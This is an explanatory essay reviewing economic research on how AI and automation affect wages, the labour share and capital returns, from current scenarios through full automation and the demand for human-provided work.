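Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The median outcome was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher and a labour share of 57.2 per cent. Opinions differed widely, with about 30 per cent of respondents expecting AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it and 49 per cent expecting it to at least halve the time. A survey of expectations cannot establish which scenario is more likely, but it shows that expecting something like the substantial one is not unusual.

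### Can a smaller share mean a higher wage?

In all three scenarios the labour share falls and the average wage rises. Automation can raise output by more than enough to make up for labour's smaller share, but a share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point further declines in the share must lower the wage. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, for a given range of technologies, the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work.

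They then apply this to rich countries, using American data from 1954 to 2019 and data for eleven others from the mid-1990s to about 2020. They find that labour's share in all twelve is still above the level that maximises wages, so more automation would raise average pay. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, for example) raises the wage by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth over the period to the falling share.

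The result depends on competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Autor and Kausik acknowledge the importance of competition. If labour's share falls because firms have gained market power, wages fall and no extra output makes up for it. Market power may have caused some of the decline in labour's share in the United States, which weakens the claim about past wage growth.

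A less visible assumption does more damage. The estimates hold overall productivity fixed while the labour share changes, and what "fixed" means turns out to depend on the unit in which capital is measured. The problem is easiest to see when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. Output per hour is then

y = A × k^(1 − λ)

where A is productivity, k is capital per hour of work and λ is the labour share. The American estimate implies that k averaged roughly $180. Lowering the labour share from 60 to 59 per cent multiplies output by 180^0.01, a rise of 5.3 per cent, and the wage goes up by 3.6 per cent. Now write the same capital as 0.18 thousand dollars. Output is multiplied by 0.18^0.01, a fall of 1.7 per cent, and the wage drops by 3.3 per cent. The machines, the workers and the hours are the same in both calculations.

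Autor and Kausik use a more general formula, with an estimated elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, but the sign of its result also depends on the unit of measurement. The formula implies that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises the wage by 2.4 per cent if the unit is dollars, but lowers it by about 2 per cent if the unit is thousands of dollars. Re-estimating the elasticity in thousands of dollars could restore the original sign only if the estimate were below about 0.1, far outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that they cite from earlier studies.

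Under this assumption, the unit used to measure capital, rather than observed savings from machines, determines how much automation changes the cost of a task. Measuring capital in dollars implies that the cost of each newly automated task falls by a factor of about 180, compared with 2.2 in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Measuring it in thousands of dollars implies that the task becomes more than five times as expensive, in which case no firm would automate it.

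The theorem holds, but the twelve-country estimate does not show that rich countries would gain from a lower labour share. The 16 per cent figure for past wage growth has the same problem because it relies on the same formula. Whether wages rise as labour's share falls depends on how much automation saves per task and how easily firms can add capital, and neither can be inferred from the labour share.

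### Which workers gain

An average wage also doesn't show what happens within an occupation. Most jobs combine tasks that need different levels of expertise. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If software does a bookkeeper's adding up but leaves the judgements about doubtful entries, fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, and those who are can charge more. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

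MIT Sloan gives Thompson's example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets was once hard to acquire. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, which lowered wages and brought in many more drivers. Autor and Thompson tracked the expertise that more than 300 occupations required between 1980 and 2018. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the simpler tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed the expert ones. This helps to explain why automating routine work often reduced the number of jobs in routine occupations without reducing their pay. Wages and employment can each give a misleading picture of who has gained, since the taxi drivers who already knew the streets lost while newcomers who could now get the job gained.

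AI can open up jobs in the same way without taking over any task completely, by letting workers do a task well with less skill. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. They estimated a model with five kinds of skill from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, and used language models to rate how AI would change each task. Workers in the model can switch occupations and learn on the job.

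In the middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent. The ratio of a high wage (above what 90 per cent of workers earn) to a low one (above what only 10 per cent earn) falls by 24 per cent. Simplification causes most of this narrowing, while automation and assistance cause most of the rise in average wages. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. The occupations that gain the most workers, such as taxi driving, are often those whose relative wages fall the most.

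Those figures assume that everyone adopts AI. Lower-skilled workers have been slower to adopt it so far, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, the wage ratio still falls by 15 per cent but the rise in average wages shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The fall in inequality therefore looks more robust than the gain in average pay, at least in this model. Both results depend on language models' ratings of how AI will affect tasks, though Althoff and Reichardt report that these ratings agree with experts' assessments and experimental results.

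Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a much less equal result. They sort workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. Some, such as machine-learning engineers, can help build it. Others, such as routine coders and translators, do work that it can replace, although in the main version of the model they can also find jobs producing AI. The rest, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. Labour produces AI in this model, so as AI improves, the AI industry draws workers away from other firms.

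A replaced worker's wage equals the price of the AI that can do the same work. As AI gets cheaper, that wage falls, both in absolute terms and relative to other workers' wages. Workers who build AI gain twice, because they are in demand both in the AI industry and at the firms that use its products. Everyone else's wage rises in line with GDP.

Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with equal numbers of the three types of worker, all earning the same wage before firms adopt AI. Their equations imply that AI's productivity must rise by 73 per cent between the point where firms begin to use it and the point where it has taken over all the replaced workers' old tasks. Over that period, GDP and the other workers' wage each rise by 10 per cent, while the builders' wage rises by 65 per cent and the replaced workers' wage falls by 45 per cent. The model has no capital or land, so labour receives all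 income throughout, even though wages become much more unequal.

The replaced workers' wage starts to rise with GDP again once AI has taken over all their old tasks, though from a much lower level. This happens only because these workers can also work in producing AI. If only the builders could do that work, the replaced workers' wage would keep falling as AI improved.

In this model, retraining replaced workers as AI builders does not narrow the gap between builders' wages and those of workers competing with AI. More builders make AI cheaper to produce, and cheaper AI lowers the competing workers' wages until the ratio between the two wages returns to its earlier level. Retraining still helps those who retrain, and more people earn the higher wage.

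Much of the disagreement between the two models comes from their assumptions about what workers can do. Althoff and Reichardt allow people to change occupation and let AI make difficult jobs accessible to them, so a translator might use AI to do a paralegal's work. Jackson and Kanik fix each person's type, and AI in their model competes with replaceable workers without making other jobs easier to enter. Their model fits a translator who has no other trade and whose clients now use AI directly.

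## How fast capital can be added

A firm that replaces a translator with software needs computers to run it. If data centre builders can supply as many computers as firms want at the old price, translation gets cheaper and the saving goes to everyone who buys translations, workers included. If they cannot, firms using the same software bid against each other for the existing computers, and much of the saving goes to the computers' owners.

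### The factor-price frontier

In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages and rental payments use up all of income:

Y = wL + rK

Y is output, w the real wage, L labour, r the rental price of capital and K the capital stock. For small changes, the growth of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. With s_L and s_K for the shares of labour and capital,

growth of Y = s_L × (growth of w + growth of L) + s_K × (growth of r + growth of K)

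Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. To find it, subtract s_L × growth of L and s_K × growth of K from both sides:

growth of TFP = s_L × growth of w + s_K × growth of r

A technology's factor-price frontier is the set of combinations of wage and rental price that it can support. A better technology moves the frontier outwards, and the equation shows how the gain can be shared. The equation has no term for whether machines replace people or help them, and no elasticity of substitution, so displacement in the Anthropic Institute's model lowers the average wage only through its effect on the rental price.

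Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income and productivity rises by 3 per cent. If the rental price of capital stays the same, the wage rises by 5 per cent, because the whole gain goes to labour's 60 per cent share. Each 1 per cent rise in the rental price reduces that increase by two thirds of a percentage point. If the rental price rises by 7.5 per cent, the wage does not change, and if it rises by more, the wage falls despite the higher productivity.

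The rental price of capital can rise because savers demand a higher return or because machines cost more to make. The $40,000 delivery van that had to earn $7,000 in its first year at an interest rate of 5 per cent would have to earn $7,800 at 7 per cent. If the interest rate stays at 5 per cent but the van costs a tenth more to buy, it must earn $7,700.

### When the average wage cannot fall

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves that if neither of these things happens, any improvement in technology raises the average real wage in the long run. The theorem assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and capital goods that do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. For simplicity, it also assumes that rich and poor households spend their money in the same proportions.

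In an economy with a single good, the whole gain from a better technology goes to wages if the return on capital stays the same. Workers receive the output that remains after firms have paid for capital. A better technology produces more from the same workers and machines, so more remains for workers. Firms may also buy more machines, but the last machine adds only as much output as it costs, so buying it takes nothing from workers.

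The theorem allows labour's share of income to fall if the capital stock grows enough. It also allows some wages to drop to zero and a majority of workers to lose, as long as the gains of the rest are larger. But Caselli and Manning show that at least one type of worker must gain, even if capital goods become more expensive. If people can move between occupations freely enough to keep relative wages fixed, every type gains. They consider such free movement a fair approximation for the long run, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously over time while relative wages have changed only modestly. This long-run result offers less reassurance to workers who cannot easily switch, such as a mid-career translator with no other trade.

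Each assumption can fail. For example, labour and capital don't have constant returns if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth needed to build robots. The owners of the rare earth could then take the gain instead of workers.

Imperfect competition does not harm workers if firms' mark-ups over cost stay constant, but it can if the technology raises them. Suppose firms charge 10 per cent above cost, and a new technology cuts costs by 4 per cent but lets the firms that own it charge 15 per cent above cost. The price rises from 1.10 to 1.104 times the old cost, so workers on the same pay can buy slightly less than before.

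Capital goods can become more expensive if a technology makes machines more useful but no easier to build. Caselli and Manning model an economy in which one group of workers makes consumer goods and another makes machines. Suppose, for illustration, that such an economy produces $100 million of clothes a year. Clothing workers earn $70 million, loom-makers earn $12 million, and loom owners keep $18 million after replacing worn-out looms. A new technique then raises output to $105 million and makes looms 40 per cent more valuable to clothing firms. Loom-makers cannot build looms any faster, so loom prices also rise by 40 per cent. Clothing workers' pay falls to $63 million, while loom-makers' pay rises to $16.8 million and the owners' income rises to $25.2 million. Workers' total pay falls from $82 million to $79.8 million, although the interest rate has not changed.

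The fall depends on clothing workers being unable to become loom-makers. It also requires machines to become more expensive relative to clothes. Most data show capital goods becoming cheaper relative to consumer goods, though a shortage of AI chips could reverse that trend for a time.

Caselli and Manning treat a rising interest rate as only hypothetical. In standard growth models, the long-run rate depends on how fast the economy grows and how impatient people are, and Caselli and Manning see no reason why new machines would make people less patient. If the rate did rise, workers would suffer from too little investment, not too much, according to slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*. Adding machines would bring their rental price back down.

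The theorem compares one long-run position with another, so it doesn't describe the years in between. It also no longer holds if robots become perfect substitutes for people, because labour is then no longer scarce.

### Wages at different speeds of investment

The important number for the years in between is the elasticity of capital supply, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is infinite, firms can rent any amount of capital at the old price, as they might in a small country that borrows from the rest of the world. If ε is zero, the stock cannot grow.

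In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, AI's reach, adoption and log gain per task in 2030 multiply to 0.054 (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45), so the wage ends about 5.5 per cent above its path without AI if the rental price does not change. Korinek and colleagues assume an ε of 3, at which the rental price rises by 4.6 per cent. The frontier equation then gives a wage gain of roughly 2.4 per cent. The exact solution gives 1.9 per cent, mainly because capital's share grows along the way, so each further rise in the rental price lowers the wage more. In the exact solution, slow investment therefore removes about two thirds of the wage gain.

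These figures assume full employment. The table uses the full simulation, which includes unemployment and gives 5.6 and 2.1 per cent for the same two cases. Changes are relative to a path without AI, on which the labour share is 60 per cent and the net return to capital is 6.5 per cent.

| Outcome in 2030 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
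| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labour share, extreme scenario | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Capital stock, extreme scenario | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
| Net return to capital, extreme scenario | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

In the extreme scenario the labour share falls by fairly similar amounts in all four columns, while the change in the average wage ranges from a loss of 9 per cent to a gain of 30 per cent. Even in the last column, where owners earn no more on each machine than before, the labour share falls by 11 percentage points because there are 82 per cent more machines.

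Korinek and colleagues also derive the approximate value of ε above which AI raises the average wage:

ε* ≈ (1/s_L) × [s_K − σ + ψ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))]

The symbols are the same as in the model's labour-share formula. The threshold is high when AI mostly replaces people (high ψ), creates few new tasks (low ρ) and saves little on each task (low a). It does not depend on how widely firms use AI, because to a first approximation wider use increases the gain and the demand for capital in the same proportion. In the substantial scenario the formula gives a threshold of 1.3, and solving the model exactly at full employment gives about 1.7. The formula is unreliable for changes as large as those in the extreme scenario, where it gives a threshold just below 1 even though the wage falls by 9.2 per cent when ε is 1.

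Korinek and colleagues chose 3 without a direct measurement. They say it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that AI mostly needs computing capacity, which firms finance in a world market and build in a year or two.

A value of 3 may be too high for the extreme scenario, given how much capital the economy would have to add. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of GDP, so a stock 56 per cent larger means extra capital worth nearly two years of GDP. Building almost all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take additional investment of more than half of GDP each year. Without AI, the model economy invests only about a quarter of GDP in total. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, and foreign savers could finance part of it. But the United States is too large to borrow on that scale without pushing up returns, particularly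 if other countries are building data centres too. In such a rapid transformation, the wage loss in the first column looks at least as plausible as the gain in the second.

### Why returns might stay high

Given enough time, savers should be able to finance any amount of capital. The usual growth model treats the population as one family that lives forever. If the return on capital exceeds the family's rate of impatience, the family saves more until the extra capital brings the return back down to that rate. In the long run, the supply of capital is therefore perfectly elastic, and workers get the whole productivity gain.

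Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, drop the immortal family. In their model, each household has a constant chance every year of losing its whole fortune. This stands in for deaths without a bequest, heirs who spend everything and businesses that fail. Because fortunes keep disappearing, people who start with nothing but their wages must keep rebuilding the capital stock. Automation makes capital larger relative to wages, so households must build up wealth faster, and they do that only if the return is higher. Without economic growth, the long-run return in their model is

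return = impatience + p × c × capital's net share of income

where p is the yearly chance of losing the fortune and c measures how much people dislike postponing their spending. Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5 per cent and c at 2. If automation raises capital's net share from 20 to 30 per cent, the return rises permanently by 0.9 percentage points.

Moll and colleagues chose p by assuming that saving responds strongly enough for a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the return to eventually increase the capital stock by about 5 per cent. This is an ε of about 6 in the table's units, and they consider it generous because much of the evidence points to a weaker response. Korinek and colleagues halved it to get their ε of 3, partly because the economy in Moll and colleagues' model takes decades to adjust.

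Moll and colleagues assume that automation caused the whole rise in capital's share of American income before depreciation, from 34.5 per cent in 1980 to about 43 per cent in 2014. They also assume that it made the automated tasks 30 per cent cheaper, which raises TFP by only 2.5 per cent. In their model, the return on capital rises from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent and output grows by 11 per cent, while the average wage ends about 1 per cent lower in the long run. If the model assumed an immortal family instead, the same automation would have raised the wage.

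At the same ε of 6, the average wage rises by 18.3 per cent in the extreme AI scenario, largely because extreme AI cuts the cost of a task by 55 per cent instead of 30. This leaves a much larger gain to divide between wages and the higher return to capital. An upward-sloping supply of capital does not by itself make wages fall, but it makes the size of the cost saving much more important.

Returns since 1980 fit this account better than they fit the model of the immortal family. Moll and colleagues report that three measures of the return on American business capital rose by about one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Over roughly the same period, the return on safe assets such as government bonds fell by about three points. They attribute the gap to the risk of owning businesses, which only some households can bear, so automation can raise business returns while safe returns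 fall for other reasons. They acknowledge that higher mark-ups or lower taxes on capital would also raise the return to wealth, so the evidence that returns rose is stronger than the evidence that automation caused the rise.

### What the data-centre boom can reveal

American spending on computing capacity for AI grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, according to estimates by Korinek and McKelvey cited in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*. The quality-adjusted output of AI grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year, so each dollar of computing produced nearly nine times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that AI work was becoming much cheaper. Better software may account for much of this, and the rent on a given chip could still have risen.

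The elasticity ε cannot be estimated from growth in spending alone. If spending on chips rises by 140 per cent, buyers might be getting 2.4 times as many chips at the old price, which would imply an infinite elasticity. They might instead be getting twice as many at a price 20 per cent higher (an elasticity of about 3.8), or 60 per cent more at a price 50 per cent higher (about 1.2). These elasticities cover nearly the whole range of the table, from falling wages to the largest gains. Telling them apart requires data on how the rental price of the same chip changes over time, adjusted for price falls caused by improvements in chip-making.

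The model's ε also covers all capital, including houses, lorries and factories, while the boom concerns only one part of it. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, an advance in AI raises the return on every kind of capital and moves investment from ordinary equipment into AI. Data centres can therefore multiply while the total capital stock grows slowly and an electrician pays more to finance a new van. In the same paper's model, longer lives lower returns because people save more for retirement.

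## When machines can do all the work

Caselli and Manning's theorem that better technology raises the average wage no longer applies once machines are perfect substitutes for people. In thought experiments about that case, economists usually assume that machines can do every task people can do (which AI researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI), that firms can keep adding machines, and that customers do not care whether a person or a machine did the work.

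### A race between automation and saving

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding two numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, though people do it without thinking. People can do every task. Machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, which rises as computing power grows. The tasks are gross complements, and in any task a machine can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker.

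When machines can do only a few tasks, people have the rest to themselves and a worker earns more than a machine. As automation spreads, the same machines have to cover more tasks and the same workers crowd into fewer. Eventually some workers go back to tasks that machines can also do. From then on a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns, even though some tasks still need people. With K units of capital and L workers, this happens when

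share of tasks that machines can do = K / (K + L)

Suppose there are ten units of capital per worker and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. As automation spreads, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level, peaking when machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks. It falls back to its starting level by the time machines can do 91 per cent. Output is then eleven times its starting level, and labour receives one eleventh of it.

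More capital delays the drop. With a hundred units per worker, it would not be complete until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and saving. Korinek and Suh work out who wins when the tasks left to people shrink by a constant percentage each year and never run out. In their calibration the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and capital can grow by at most 18 per cent a year in the long run. Their formulas then give these results:

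| Tasks left to people shrink by | Long-run wage growth | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2% a year | Settles above zero |
| 15% a year | 6% a year | Tends to zero |
| 20% a year | None, after falling to what a machine earns | Tends to zero |

In the middle row, output grows by 18 per cent a year and wages by only 6 per cent, so labour's share of output must fall towards zero. Korinek and Suh's proposition has the share rising to one in this case, but their proof implies that it falls to zero. They conclude that wages may rise for ever if automation is slow enough.

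The brain's computing power is finite, so the complexity of human work may have an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually reach it, and the wage then falls to what a machine earns, no matter how much people have saved. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, guessed in May 2023 that artificial general intelligence was 5 to 20 years away, and Korinek and Suh simulate both ends of that range. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a final wage a little over a third of its initial level, while output grows by 18 per cent a year.

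In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first. Around the ninth year, the economy has enough capital for labour to be scarce again, and wages start to grow.

The collapse lasts so long partly because these simulations hold other technology fixed. If machines also do research, each unit of capital becomes more productive and wages rise too. A fixed supply of land or minerals holds wages down. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority who can still do the hardest tasks earn ever more, while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine costs for the same work.

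In the 20-year case, wages could grow exponentially instead of collapsing if a government slowed automation from about the fourteenth year. The loss of output would be small at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

### When compute does the essential work

In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine matches a person equally well at every task it can do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) allows machines to be much better at some tasks than at others. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, and that the economy's total compute grows without limit.

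The first premise covers physical work, with compute standing for a bundle of computing and energy. It also covers work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo argues that an AI therapist that is always available and knows the patient perfectly could, with enough compute, make up for any lack of warmth. The premise requires only that such a therapist be possible, even if it might be far too expensive to use.

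Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot grow indefinitely without bottleneck work, so either the amount of this work must grow too or its marginal value must rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Examples include the arts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics.

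In the long run machines take on all bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained the power grid while compute kept growing. The supply of everything else would grow while the amount of maintenance stayed fixed, so an extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the compute needed to do the same job, and firms would switch to machines.

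Once that has happened, people and compute simply add up. Take the care home from the earlier section, where paperwork and personal care are equally important and the elasticity between them is 0.5. Suppose a unit of paperwork takes one unit of compute and a unit of care takes ten. Before machines could provide care, the home produced nothing without its carer. Now the carer's work is worth as much to the home as ten more units of compute, so the manager can count the two together:

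output = A × (compute + 10 × number of carers)

A is what one more unit of compute adds to output, about 0.115 in this case. The carer's wage is ten times that, or 1.15, which is the value of the compute needed to do the same work.

| Care home with one carer | Output | Carer's wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines, so the carer does both tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Software does the paperwork (100 units of compute) | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
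| Machines can do both tasks (100 units) | 12.7 | 1.15 | 9% |
| Machines can do both tasks (1 million units) | 115,000 | 1.15 | 0.001% |

Restrepo shows that production takes this additive form whatever the original production function, as long as it has constant returns to scale. People end up doing the work that saves the most compute. The cap on wages also applies to supplementary work. If a potter earned more than the cost of the compute that could make the pots, firms would automate pottery. People still do such work because so many of them are available for it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

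Labour's share therefore cannot exceed the share of human brains in the economy's total computing power:

limit on labour's share = people × compute per person replaced / (total compute + people × compute per person replaced)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate, which is equivalent to only 100,000 brains. The limit on labour's share of income is then above 99.99 per cent, too high to constrain it. With a million times as much compute, 10^27, the limit would fall to 7.4 per cent.

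With the higher figure for the brain's computation, the limit is still 89 per cent when compute reaches 10^27, and it falls to 7.4 per cent only at 10^29. By Restrepo's figures, the world's compute grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. A millionfold increase would take 54 years at that pace, or 20 years if compute doubled every year. The limit also depends on the assumption that replacing a person takes about as much computation as a brain performs. If better software could replace a person with a hundredth of that computation, the limit would fall as if total compute had grown a hundredfold.

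The constant wage in the table is less robust than the vanishing labour share. When Restrepo lets compute do scientific research as well, technology improves for as long as compute grows, which makes each unit of compute or labour more productive. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and technology, slowed by ideas getting harder to find, grows by 10 per cent, then output grows by 30 per cent and wages by 10 per cent, while labour's share still tends to zero. Ray and Mookherjee had found the same combination of rising wages and a vanishing labour share in a 2022 model, which *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites.

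### Where comparative advantage helps

People who expect work to survive AI often appeal to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The principle supports a positive wage. Compute used to look after a patient cannot be used to design a drug at the same time, so replacing a carer always means giving up other work the compute could have done, and an employer will pay the carer up to the value of that work.

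Comparative advantage does not support the claim that labour's share of income will be stable. Restrepo points out that the principle implies only that at least one of two trading countries specialises. If one is much larger, it produces both goods, and its own costs set the price at which they trade. The textbook example, in which each country specialises in one good and needs the other, suggests that AI would leave some essential tasks to people for good, but the principle does not guarantee this.

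For example, an island of a thousand people sells fish, at the continent's price, to a continent with its own fishing fleet. If the continent's economy grows a hundredfold and the price of fish stays the same, the islanders are no poorer, but their share of the two places' combined income falls to about a hundredth of what it was.

The argument that people would still earn a positive wage assumes that employing them costs a firm nothing beyond their pay. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel suggests that firms organised around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people may find it hard to fit a person in. Trammell agrees, and adds that a person who did a tenth of a job might reduce the speed or quality of the whole. If that loss were greater than the value of the person's work, a firm would not hire them at any positive wage.

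### Better off than when?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up worse off than before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 per cent of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced goods in the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1 per cent of the old output and could pay themselves the old wages. In a competitive economy, moving workers cannot raise output, so these workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument fails if the workers also need land or some other resource that the AI economy is bidding for.

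This argument compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. In the care home, that economy is the first row of the table, where the wage is 0.50. A worker today is closer to the second row, where software already does part of the work and the wage is 1.96. Full automation brings the wage to 1.15, which is higher than with no compute but lower than with partial automation. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this result. Their wage falls to its level in an economy without machines because their machines match people equally well at every task.

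Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, also find it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is distributed, in which case workers might no longer earn the value of what they produce.

Like Caselli and Manning, they doubt that production would have constant returns to scale if it needs scarce materials such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo's function also maps tasks directly to consumers' satisfaction, so it makes assumptions about tastes as well as production. People change what they buy as they get richer. They have enough of some things, and they want others mainly because their neighbours lack them. Some people also want to work for the sake of creating or learning.

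One objection to the premise that AGI can do all work is that compute cannot replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. This need not rule out unlimited growth, since machines only have to do enough tasks for output to keep growing, but it matters more for how income is divided. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people always do one essential physical task, and labour keeps a constant share of income. The share is constant only because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between physical and cognitive work. If the two were gross complements, labour's share would rise towards one.

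Thompson and colleagues also question how soon compute could become abundant. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Chips designed for parallel computing kept improving quickly for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Even where AI can already do a task, employing a person may be cheaper. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

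Workers' pay during the transition depends partly on whether compute or software limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make the switch worthwhile. Wages then move smoothly, and Restrepo shows that total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but software is the limit, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. People who do one of the last bottleneck tasks can earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when software can do the task. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and software to limit others.

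A sudden breakthrough can also make chips scarce. Korinek and Suh model a block of tasks that becomes automatable before anyone has built the chips to do them. The first chips earn as much as the workers they replace, and wages fall as more chips are added. Once chips do all of these tasks, further chips make the remaining workers more productive, so wages recover while the return on chips falls to that on other capital. Until then, the extra return on chips is a quasi-rent.

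### Work that customers want a person to do

An athlete's work is an example of a human-intrinsic good, one that customers value partly because a person provides it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such goods could keep labour's share high, though he doubts that it will. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

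where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so anyone could live well without human services. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction one more unit gives, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. If L stays at 1 while K grows, the share of spending on human services changes as follows:

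| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

When K is already large, doubling it cuts its price by much more than half, so total spending on machine-made goods falls. The supply of human services cannot grow in the same way, and their share of spending approaches 100%. Eventually everyone who works provides something like music or sport, and people spend nearly all their income on one another's services.

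Standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as a single product. In these models, labour keeps its share only if making machines also still requires people. Trammell separates the two, so machines can build machines on their own while human labour remains a scarce input to what households consume. Standard models also usually assume that rich and poor households divide their budgets in the same way, which rules out luxuries.

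In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argues that people tend to prefer some kinds of work to be done by a person. Imas calls this work the relational sector, which includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and the arts. A doctor's job could belong to it even if software did everything except deliver the diagnosis, as long as patients would pay more to hear it from a person.

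Part of the case rests on how economies changed in the past. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent are now, because people spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. Rich households also spend a larger share of their budgets on restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, Imas expects spending to shift towards services like these.

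Imas and Mandel tested the taste for human work by letting people bid for art prints. When a print was one of a kind instead of one of many, bids rose by 44 per cent if a person had made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI had. Imas infers that buyers see AI's work as reproducible by nature. In another example, Starbucks cut staff in favour of automation, judged this a mistake and began to hire more baristas per shop.

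Imas claims less than Trammell's formula implies, namely that labour's share may well fall, but not to zero. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from a world where machines cannot match people. Education, care and hospitality employ nearly 50 million Americans, but no machine can yet do most of those jobs well, so we can infer little from that number about whether customers would reject an equally good machine. The art experiment does isolate the preference for human work, but buyers may value art as a link to the artist, and patients may not value having a nurse change a dressing in the same way.

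Law or custom could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", which society may keep human even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even if all work could be automated. Korinek and Suh also note that such rules would come under pressure, since it would be hard to defend human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

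### Why the taste for human work may not be enough

Things other than people would also stay scarce. Trammell's Forethought essay lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, patented products and raw materials, any of which could take a growing share of income for the same reason. Human performance does not clearly start with a larger share than these. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of US GDP, with a wage bill below 0.6 per cent, while mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent.

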